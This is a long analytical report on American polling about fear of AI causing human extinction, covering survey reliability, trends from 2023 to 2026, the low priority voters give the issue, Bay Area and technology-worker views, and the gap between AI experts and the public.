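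Many respondents have probably never thought about human extinction before a pollster asks about it. Elsey and Moss warn that such surveys may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers people give only because they were asked. Several results suggest this happens often.

Some answers are inconsistent. In YouGov's second poll, 43% of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, but 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone worried about a specific cause ending humanity must also be worried about humanity ending. YouGov attributed the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, a tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general statement that includes it. Similarly, 41% were concerned in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, fewer than were concerned about AI or nuclear weapons, which are both technologies.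 Naming a vivid example seems to create some of the concern that polls record.

Percentage answers look more precise but aren't necessarily more thoughtful. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in June 2023 for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the average answer was 26%. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said exactly zero. A few high answers can pull the average well above the median. If five people say 0%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 74%, their average is 26%, although only two of them gave a number that high. A headline saying that Americans see a one in four chance of extinction would therefore misrepresent most of them.

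The format may also have changed what people reported. In the April survey, an estimated 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely", apparently within ten years. Two months later, half gave a probability of 15% or more by 2100. The longer period accounts for some of the difference, but few people would call a 15% chance, roughly that of rolling a six, "not at all likely". Rethink Priorities cautions that respondents may not fully grasp what different probabilities imply, and that their answers could depend heavily on how the question is asked. The initial answers in AI Impacts' survey had a similar average and median, so groups do at least give similar numbers when asked in a similar way.

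Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is on offer. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 about two opposite statements, that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person and that it would make life worse. The survey did not cover extinction.

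| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make life better | 45.4% | 25.9% | 28.7% |
| AI will make life worse | 34.9% | 34.6% | 30.4% |

If people responded only to the content, about as many would agree that life will get better as would disagree that it will get worse, but 45% agreed with the first statement and only 35% disagreed with the second. Optimism and pessimism each got about 10 points more support when people could express it by agreeing with a statement than when they had to disagree with the opposite one. Some respondents may have thought that AI would improve life in some ways and worsen it in others, so the true bias toward agreeing could be smaller. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed with each statement, which suggests that many had no settled view of AI's effects even on ordinary life.

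Questions about concern may have a similar weakness, since "somewhat concerned" is easy to say and sounds responsible. A quarter of YouGov's respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. One in ten were concerned about all nine threats on the list, which is about a fifth of those concerned about AI. They may be sincerely anxious, but their answers show little about their views of AI in particular.

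Careless clicking is a smaller problem. Pollsters try to catch it with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Rethink Priorities removes people who fail them. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation of AI, instead factored the checks into its weighting of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, according to its *AI Toplines* (2026). If one in ten of Politico's respondents had clicked at random among six choices, including "don't know", each choice would have gained about 1.7 points. That would be about a quarter of the 7% who saw no risk, but only a tenth of the 17% who chose "almost certain". Carelessness proportionally inflates rare answers most, so it is a better reason to doubt very low figures than high ones.

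There is also good evidence that the answers are not just noise. YouGov got 46% twice in April 2023, with different samples and different preceding questions, and YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) shows 43% that November. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65, although the two groups worried equally about nuclear weapons. Among people who often used AI tools, 63% were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Random answers would not produce such patterns. People may make up their answers on the spot, but they draw on real attitudes to technology, and perhaps on films they have seen, so the totals stay much the same when a pollster repeats the question.

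Answers about what to do also depend on the options pollsters offer. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% wanted a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Support for rules was much broader. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails, and 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, so people may want someone else to check the companies' work even if they haven't decided what they think about extinction.

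## Has the fear grown, and why do so few people rank it among their main concerns?

About as many Americans worried about AI ending the human race in spring 2026 as in spring 2023, with a dip in between. Liberals have since become more worried, but the warnings of September 2026 barely changed public opinion on whether AI does more good or harm. Few people treat the danger as a leading political issue. In the early summer of 2026, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and only 6% put AI, for any reason, among their two most important issues.

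### Three years of the same question

People answer different questions about extinction very differently, so tracking changes in opinion requires repeating the same question. YouGov (2023) first asked Americans on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and has repeated the question several times since.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
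|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The low of 36% that MarketingProfs reported was probably a real fall in concern. The later polls had about 1,100 respondents each and a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the margin on the difference between two of them is 5 to 6 points. The 9-point rise from late 2024 to spring 2026 is well above that. The 1-point gap between the first and last rows could easily be chance. In the latest poll, by YouGov (2026), 18% had no opinion, up from 13% in the first. Among people who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned in 2026 and 53% in 2023.

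The 2025 recovery in concern about extinction seems to have been part of a broader souring on AI among Americans. Between March and June, according to YouGov (2025), the share who were very concerned rose by five points each for deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and the loss of face-to-face contact. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% to 47%. It was 46% in spring 2026, so that shift had levelled off too.

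Pew Research Center has a longer series on a broader subject, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the "more concerned" share at 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and between 50% and 52% every year since. Nearly all the growth therefore came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, at about the time ChatGPT spread and the first open letters made news. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, took place in June 2026.

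The steady total since 2023 conceals large changes by age.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

The national figure hardly changed for three years, but opinion shifted within age groups. Adults under 30 used to be the least concerned group, and most of them are now more concerned than excited. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell by 12 points after 2023.

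### Whether September 2026 made a difference

The September warnings seem to have raised concern moderately at most, mainly on the left. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good, which Quinnipiac University Poll describes as "little changed" from March. If the warnings had alarmed many people who used to feel positive about AI, the figures should have moved. The question would have missed anyone who already expected harm and came to expect something worse.

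Quinnipiac's more striking figure, the 73% who were concerned about human survival, is poor evidence that the news that month had made people more afraid, because a similar question had got a similar answer nine months earlier. Renbarger (2026), in *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI*, reviewed 13 polls for the newsletter Newcomer. In one of them, a YouGov survey from December 2025, 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could be a "risk to humanity", and 39% were very concerned, compared with 38% in Quinnipiac's poll. The pollsters and the wording differ, so the comparison can't show that concern fell.

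YouGov's extinction question does show a rise in concern among liberals, but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the liberal share had reached 61% and the conservative share was 44%. Liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, so their 19-point rise would add about five points to the national figure if nobody else changed their mind. The comparison covers three years, so some of the rise may have come before Jacob Coxon's post.

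Renbarger cites Pew data showing that the two parties reached roughly the same level of concern about AI between 2020 and 2025, as Democrats became more concerned and Republicans, who had been the more worried party, became slightly less so. By September 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried, perhaps because President Trump's support for the industry had made worry about AI a way for his opponents to express their dislike of him. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov also reported that concern was rising that month, though this was concern about AI's risks in general.

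In an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that works with the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). So most people were still uneasy a month after the warnings, but one poll can't show whether their unease had grown since August.

### Belief without priority

In The Argument's poll, few of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction ranked it as a top issue. Jain reports that 27% of registered voters said extinction from AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% said extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% did both.

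| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity ranked it as a leading issue (2 ÷ 27), compared with between 5% and 6% of other voters (4 ÷ 73), so the belief made hardly any difference to how they ranked AI.

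The 2% is the difference between two rounded numbers, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. If it is 1%, about 4% of believers ranked AI highly, half the rate among other voters. If it is 3%, about 11% did, roughly three times the rate among other voters. Either way, at least about nine in ten believers thought two other issues mattered more.

Voters who did put AI near the top mostly had other reasons. About two-thirds of them (4 ÷ 6) did not think extinction likely.

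A top-two question doesn't distinguish a voter who ranks AI third from one who never thinks about it. It also measures what people want politicians to deal with, which is different from what frightens them. Still, AI ranks low in other countries and on longer lists. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to win public support for regulating AI, describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

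### The fears that come first

When people worry about AI, they mostly worry about its effects on everyday life. In the largest survey on this, Anthropic (2026), YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. Job loss came first, with 64% at least somewhat worried. Cognitive dependency, meaning that people rely on AI until they can't think for themselves, came second at 56%, and misinformation came third at 52%.

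Only those three harms worried a majority. Each harm on the list worried at least a quarter of people, so between a quarter and a half worried about AI "going rogue". Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all ranked above it.

Anthropic has an interest in these results. It sells AI, it chose the 20 harms, and it presented the findings alongside its own proposals for regulation. But it also published some unflattering findings, including that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Its main finding also matches polls by organisations that don't sell AI. Renbarger concluded from the 13 polls that losing jobs was "hands down" the biggest fear about AI.

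But that conclusion depends on how pollsters ask the question. YouGov's spring 2026 poll used the same answer scale for every threat, and job losses ranked well down the list.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Loss of privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
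| Harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 37% | 65% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

People may pick job loss when they choose what worries them personally and deepfakes when they rate dangers to society, but human extinction ranks far behind on both kinds of list. YouGov asked about 15 other harms, and even the one that caused the least concern, the reinforcement of social biases, was 20 points ahead of extinction.

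Four in five respondents were concerned about a decline in human oversight, which is close to what researchers mean by loss of control. The respondents were probably thinking of a computer turning down a loan or an insurance claim, with no person to appeal to. Many people seem to worry about machines making decisions but not to expect that this will end in extinction.

Fear of job losses has also grown, while concern about extinction has stayed level. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Fewer people worry about their own jobs, but that share is rising too. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 30% of employed Americans were concerned in March 2026 that AI might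 make their jobs obsolete, compared with 21% in April 2025 and 24% in May 2023.

### Distance from daily life

The best-supported explanation for extinction's low rank is that people have never experienced anything like it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested this indirectly in October 2025 by asking 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. It used 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

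Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth of the six.

This method shows only relative strength, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. A single unpopular message, about AI as a therapist, lowered the score of the whole mental-health theme, and a better-written warning about extinction might have done better than the three tested. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they went on to sign anything.

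YouGov's spring 2026 poll fits this explanation. It found that 61% of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Nearly half thought it would be bad for society, while 28% thought it would be bad for them. About three-quarters said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost work to AI. Extinction is even further from most people's experience than job losses. It may also seem far off in time, because many people who consider it likely don't expect it within ten years, and it is reasonable for them to worry first about immediate problems such as paying rent.

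Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with the magazine's editor, made a similar point. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

Distance can't explain everything, because people also worry about harms they haven't felt. In Anthropic's survey, only about a fifth of those worried about depending on AI said they would feel significant disruption if it disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. But dependence on AI is easy to picture, because most people have watched a relative stare at a phone all evening. They have no similar experience to help them picture extinction.

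### Fear of death, and other explanations

Besides distance, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that extinction warnings fail because people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth. It bases all three explanations on research into other subjects and acknowledges that there is no direct experimental evidence for them for AI. The message test shows that extinction warnings did badly but doesn't show why.

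Its own results count against the first reason, that people simply turn away from death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. Messages about children did better still, although people in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

Nuclear weapons are another awkward case. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* accepts that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced opinion and policy. It responds that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of their own cities. This is sensible, but it makes experience the deciding factor rather than the fear of death.

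People might also ignore a danger because they see nothing they can do about it. The same focus groups provide some support for this. Participants cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone worried about losing a job can take a course, but no individual can do much to prepare for superintelligence. In Anthropic's survey, 47% of people put legal liability for harm among the three best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, and 27% included slowing development for safety. Liability is of little use against extinction because it depends on survivors to bring claims.

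A weaker explanation is that people trust somebody else to handle the problem. In Anthropic's survey, only 20% of Americans trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, barely more than trusted the companies. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%. In YouGov's spring poll, 75% wanted more regulation of AI, which suggests that most people don't think the authorities have it under control. People may still leave the problem to others they don't trust, because one more vote or signature is unlikely to change the outcome.

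The simplest explanation is that many people don't believe in the danger very firmly. Someone who had never considered the subject might tell a pollster that extinction is likely and soon forget about it. This would explain the most surprising result in The Argument's poll, that people who believed in the danger were hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority. A firm belief that everyone will probably die should have at least some effect on a person's priorities.

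People may also rank AI low because the danger seems remote. This is hard to distinguish from shallow belief, since people rarely think hard about distant things, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If people really believe in the danger but it feels distant, a visible disaster should quickly push AI up the rankings. Jain expects this and compares it to abortion. Polls before the 2022 election did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. If the belief is shallow, some people would drop it as soon as somebody reassured them, as many participants did when AI Impacts showed them counterarguments.

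### Petitions, protests and votes

People's actions are a better sign of conviction than their answers to pollsters, and few people have done much about extinction. Looking a subject up takes little effort, yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to September 2025. They rose briefly in May 2023, when the heads of the AI companies signed their statement, and hardly at all for the Bletchley Park summit. News about a teenager's suicide caused a small peak in August 2025 and also led to the first noticeable search interest in "AI regulation". Search data is volatile, and these figures end a year before Coxon's post.

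Signing a petition takes slightly more effort. The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence gathered 134,015 signatures. The United States has roughly 170 million registered voters, so the 27% who thought extinction likely would be about 46 million people. Even if every signature were theirs, fewer than one in 300 of them would have signed. Most had probably never heard of the petition, so the low share reflects the campaign's reach as well as people's conviction.

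Protesting takes much more effort, and the fight over data centres shows that Americans will organise against the AI industry. But those campaigners had a building site to object to, neighbours with the same complaint and a council that could refuse permission. People who fear superintelligence have none of these advantages. A large turnout at a protest about extinction would therefore be strong evidence that they are sincere, but a small one would not prove that they are insincere.

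The midterm elections of November 2026 are a poor measure of how strongly people believe AI could cause extinction, because a vote combines a person's views on every issue. Voters worried about power bills, jobs or children's safety could have supported a candidate who attacked AI companies without ever having thought about superintelligence.

In The Argument's poll five months earlier, about 2% of registered voters both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues, though some of them may have ranked it highly for other reasons. That is enough to decide a close race if they all vote the same way. The September warnings could have increased their number before polling day, but only asking the same question again that autumn could show by how much.

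## Do Bay Area residents see AI risk differently from other people?

Bay Area residents use AI at work more than other Californians do, and they are less pessimistic about its effect on jobs. Their views on AI safety seem similar to those of the rest of the state. No pollster seems to have published a survey asking them about extinction, so nobody knows whether they fear it more than other people do. The best evidence on their general views is a 2025 survey that probably included only about 315 of them and took place more than a year before the warnings of September 2026.

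### Closer to AI at work

Klaus and colleagues ran their survey for Carnegie California, a branch of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, between 27 June and 24 July 2025. Bay Area residents differed most from other Californians on questions about work. 55% of employed Bay Area residents used AI at work daily or occasionally, compared with 44% statewide, and 61% expected to use it more in future, compared with 48%. In each of the other four regions surveyed separately, fewer than half expected to use it more.

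Klaus and Baldassare add that Bay Area residents were less likely than other Californians to think AI would lead to fewer jobs, though they give no figure. Statewide, about half of workers expected AI to reduce their own opportunities in the long run. The share was highest in Los Angeles, at 57%. AI has revived the Bay Area's economy, but it was a central issue in the Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes of 2023.

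Bay Area workers were less gloomy, but there, as in every other region, more workers expected to lose opportunities than to gain them. More than half of Bay Area workers said that AI had changed their career or was making them consider how it might affect their prospects, while most workers elsewhere reported no effect on their plans.

### How far to trust the gaps

About a fifth of the survey's 1,601 respondents, or 315 people, probably lived in the Bay Area. The survey's stated margin of error is 3.4 points for the full sample, which probably allows for weighting. For the Bay Area group, the margin is about 3.4 × √(1,601 ÷ 315), or 7.7 points.

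The margin of error is even wider for questions asked only of workers. In DHM Research's *DHM California Pulse Survey* (2026), 63% of Californian adults had a job. If the same was true in the Bay Area, Klaus and colleagues surveyed about 200 workers there, which gives a margin of error of 9.6 points.

The statewide figures include the Bay Area, which makes the gaps between it and the rest of the state look smaller than they are. If a fifth of the state's workers live in the Bay Area, and 55% of them use AI at work compared with 44% statewide, then about 41% of workers in the rest of the state do. The gap is therefore about 14 points rather than 11. The table repeats this calculation for other questions. The last column shows the margin of error on each gap, which combines the margins for the two groups.

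| Question | Bay Area | California | Rest of state (estimate) | Gap | Margin on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect to use AI more at work (workers) | 61% | 48% | 45% | 16 | 11 |
| Use AI at work daily or occasionally (workers) | 55% | 44% | 41% | 14 | 11 |
| Support teaching AI literacy in schools | 56% | 46% | 43% | 13 | 9 |
| Very interested in AI training (workers) | 34% | 25% | 23% | 11 | 11 |
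| AI very important to the US economy | 35% | 27% | 25% | 10 | 9 |
| Comfortable with technology companies using their personal data | 33% | 25% | 23% | 10 | 9 |
| AI can help them as voters and citizens | 37% | 33% | 32% | 5 | 9 |

The first three gaps are probably real, but their size is very uncertain. The true gap in AI use at work could be anywhere from 3 to 25 points. The next three barely reach the margin of error, and with dozens of questions and five regions, some of the survey's regional differences are probably due to chance. The last gap could easily be zero.

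Even if the gap is real, it may have little to do with living near the AI companies. Bay Area residents are richer and better educated than most Californians, and people with high incomes or degrees use AI more wherever they live. Across California, 55% of workers with incomes over $100,000 used AI at work daily or occasionally, the same share as in the Bay Area, and 51% of graduates did. On AI's importance to the national economy, the figures for Bay Area residents, graduates and high earners were all 35%. Researchers would have to compare graduates in San Francisco with graduates in San Diego to find out whether the region itself matters, but the samples are too small.

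The Bay Area's lead in AI use may also be temporary. DHM Research polled 500 Californians in April 2026 and found that 54% of workers used AI tools for work often or sometimes. The question's wording differs from Carnegie's, but the result suggests that California as a whole had reached the Bay Area's level of nine months earlier.

### Which risks worry them

Klaus and Baldassare report that Bay Area residents were more concerned than other Californians about bias and discrimination, harmful content, hallucinations (AI stating false things as fact) and a decline in the quality of work. Concern about privacy, deepfakes, fraud and misinformation varied less across the state. They don't give percentages for the Bay Area, so readers can't tell how large these differences were. Statewide, 47% of Californians were worried about hallucinations, and the Bay Area figure would have to be at least about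 54% for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

Klaus and Baldassare believe that using AI more has made residents more aware of its risks. This is plausible, since people who work with a chatbot every day will have caught it making things up. But politics could explain the difference on bias equally well. In California, 89% of Democrats were at least somewhat concerned that AI might disadvantage some groups, compared with 66% of Republicans. The Bay Area is strongly Democratic. In the *2022 Silicon Valley Poll* (2022), which covered five of its nine counties, 65% of adults said they had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and 20% for Donald Trump.

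Two of the risks on Carnegie's list are more closely related to extinction than the others. Statewide, 56% of people counted "loss of human control of AI" among their biggest worries, and 38% counted the use of AI to build or deploy chemical, biological or radiological weapons. More people chose loss of control than job losses (49%), which is surprising because jobs often come first in national polls. Some people who chose loss of control may have been thinking of superintelligence, and others of everyday automated decisions.

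Klaus and colleagues published no regional figures for either risk. Klaus and Baldassare mention neither when they describe which risks the Bay Area sees differently and which the whole state agrees on. They were looking for ways the Bay Area stands alone, so they would probably have mentioned a large difference over loss of control. The sample was too small to show a moderate one.

Statewide, 53% of respondents strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and 3% strongly disagreed. Klaus and colleagues describe the answers as "relatively similar" across regions, so Bay Area residents were not much more likely than other Californians to put innovation first, even though their region profits most from AI innovation. Answers differed more by age and party. Among people aged 65 and over, 63% strongly agreed, compared with about 50% of everyone younger. Among Democrats, 60% strongly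 agreed, compared with 46% of Republicans.

TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) offers a second, less direct comparison. TechEquity, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules for AI, commissioned an online survey of 1,400 adults in spring 2025. It found that 55% of Californians were more concerned than excited about future advances in AI and 33% were more excited. The only groups in which more people were excited than concerned were younger men, adults in Orange County and people the survey classed as "tech-savvy". Assuming that TechEquity looked at the Bay Area separately, as it did other regions, residents there were neither more excited than concerned overall nor among the most worried, who included adults in Sacramento and the Inland Empire, east of Los Angeles.

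The "tech-savvy" group consists of registered voters who follow the news closely, take part in politics and often post their opinions on social media, whether or not they work in technology.

TechEquity also found that 34% were concerned that AI might take control of nuclear weapons, well below the 64% concerned about deepfakes. It was also below the 56% who worried about loss of control in Carnegie's survey a few weeks later. The two surveys asked in different ways, but respondents again seem to have been more concerned about a risk described in general terms than about a particular disaster.

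### The question nobody has asked

No published poll seems to have asked Bay Area residents, or San Franciscans alone, how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction or how much that possibility worries them. Carnegie's survey came closest, and it does not seem to have a 2026 edition.

National polls give some reason to expect Bay Area residents to fear AI more than average. By September 2026, liberals were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, and in 2023 people who often used AI tools were much more worried than those who never did. The Bay Area has many liberals and AI users. But TechEquity found that Californians who knew more about AI were calmer about its risks, though also more convinced that it needed regulation. These results don't show which effect would be stronger in the Bay Area.

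The statewide polls of 2026 don't show whether Bay Area residents see AI risk differently. DHM Research asked about jobs, regulation and the AI industry's effects on California, and the answers were mostly pessimistic. Only 25% agreed that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, and 44% thought the industry was hurting the state's economy, while 31% thought it was helping. None of the AI questions it has released is about extinction. According to the county figures in DHM Research's *DHM California Pulse* (2026), about 87 of the 500 respondents, after weighting, lived in the nine Bay Area counties, with 11 in San Francisco and none in Marin. The margin of error would be more than 10 points for the whole Bay Area and about 30 for San Francisco alone. An Emerson College poll in February, reported by the Dallas Express, had twice as many respondents but was also statewide. It found that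 63% of likely voters expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry.

Polls with enough local respondents have focused on other subjects. San Francisco voters rated 12 possible problems for GrowSF's *July 2026 Poll Results* (2026). Housing costs and homelessness ranked highest, with 81% calling each an extremely or very serious problem. AI was not on the list, so the poll can't show how much voters cared about it. DHM Research's question about the most important problem facing California is a little more informative. The answers fell into more than 20 categories, including gas prices, traffic and the governor, but none was AI.

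A regional poll by Joint Venture Silicon Valley, a local think tank, is the most obvious place to ask residents about extinction. In October 2026, just after the month of warnings, its headline findings were that optimism had fallen and distrust of technology companies had risen (Bensen, 2026, *Joint Venture survey shows optimism has ‘fizzled’ in Silicon Valley*). The poll also found that 53% of respondents thought hard work alone was not enough to get ahead and build a good life. Distrust of technology companies doesn't measure fear of extinction, because residents can distrust a company over rents, layoffs or privacy without believing that its products will kill them.

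The 2022 edition of the poll surveyed 1,736 adults, including 242 who worked in technology. That is probably more than five times as many Bay Area residents as Carnegie's survey reached, and the margin of error was 2.7 points. If a future edition used YouGov's exact question about AI ending the human race, researchers could compare the Bay Area with the country, and technology workers with their neighbours, to within about 8 points.

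The only evidence so far comes from interviews. In August 2026, the radio station KALW interviewed people in San Francisco's Dolores Park for *Question of the Bay* (2026). Ibrahima Sory Soumah, a 36-year-old who was coaching basketball there, did not use AI but had begun to question everything he saw online. In Weinstein's *What do you think of artificial intelligence?* (2026), San Franciscans considered whether AI would hurt them, help them or "gobble us up". Such interviews can show what some residents think about, but whose views they include depends on where reporters go and whom they approach.

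Bay Area residents encounter AI locally in ways that most Americans don't. Waymo's self-driving cars were on San Francisco's streets by 2024, and San Jose's mayor, Matt Mahan, has used AI widely in city services and transport. KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* (2026) reported that AI regulation was also an issue in San Francisco's congressional race in the autumn of 2026. No survey has measured whether any of this affects how residents judge the danger of AI.

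### People who work in technology

A few polls report technology workers' answers separately, but they aren't limited to the Bay Area. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked Californians about the state bill SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of advanced AI to run safety tests, and made them liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the results, published by the Future of Life Institute, technology workers supported the bill at least as much as other people did.

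| Position on SB 1047 | Work in technology | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Support the bill | 64% | 58% |
| State legislators should vote for it | 46% | 47% |
| The governor should sign it if it passes | 64% | 50% |
| Create a new state division to oversee AI developers | 71% | 51% |
| Make companies test whether large models could cause catastrophic harm | 60% | 68% |
| Require an emergency shutdown capability | 70% | 74% |

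Whether technology workers seem especially worried depends on the question. Their support is 14 points higher than other people's in the third row, but the second row shows no difference. Between those two consecutive questions, support rose by 18 points among technology workers and by three among other people. Some respondents may have thought that a governor should respect the legislature's decision, but that would not explain why technology workers in particular changed their answers.

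The small number of technology workers in the poll is a more likely reason. The poll's overall totals imply that roughly one respondent in eight worked in technology. Even in a survey of 1,000 people, that would be about 125, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points before accounting for weighting. The sponsor also chose which parts of the bill to ask about, although the main question gave both sides' arguments, including the charge that supporters were "fear mongering". The safest conclusion is that technology workers were no more hostile to the bill than other Californians, even though its opponents said it would harm the technology industry.

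Only one of these polls asked technology workers about extinction, and it was national and did not mention AI. For *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), YouGov asked people in early 2026 whether they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Of those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults. About 16% of the 2,177 respondents, or roughly 350 people, had worked in technology, so the 2-point difference is too small to be meaningful. Technology workers were also less often undecided, and among people who gave an opinion, 46% of technology workers were concerned, compared with 48% of all adults.

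In both polls, "technology" covers far more than AI. A person who sells accounting software in Fresno and a retired telephone engineer in Ohio both count as technology workers. People who build frontier models are far too few to affect either result.

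## How far apart are the people who build AI and the public?

The size of the gap depends on the question. AI researchers are far more hopeful than the public about what AI will do for work and society, and they expect it to improve faster. The typical researcher also thinks extinction is less likely than the typical American does. A smaller group, the AI safety community, is much more alarmed than the public, and many staff at the frontier labs probably are too.

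### Hopes for work and society

The best comparison comes from two 2024 surveys. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, put the same questions to 5,410 American adults from Pew Research Center's random panel and to 1,013 AI experts in the United States. The experts had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences.

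| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Positive effect on news | 18% | 10% |
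| Positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |

The 17% in the third row makes the public look more pessimistic than it was. Only 35% expected a negative effect on the country, and most of the rest expected equal good and bad or weren't sure.

The experts were not a random sample of their field. Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 of them and offered a $25 gift card after few replied at first. About 13% answered in the end. Nobody knows the make-up of the whole field, so Pew could not weight the answers to match it. The share of men affects the result, because 63% of the male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

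A newer survey shows a smaller gap. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. But the public group was largely made up of especially engaged people who had taken part in earlier research, and weighting can't fully correct for that, so Pew's panel is probably the better guide to ordinary Americans.

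The experts' optimism is mostly about the technology rather than the institutions around it. In its full report on the 2024 surveys, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Most people in both groups worried that the government would regulate too little.

### How fast they expect AI to improve

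The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. It put the question to experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9.

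| Group | Eight-hour tasks (median year) | Longest task by end of 2026 (median) | Importance by 2040 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours | 7.89 |
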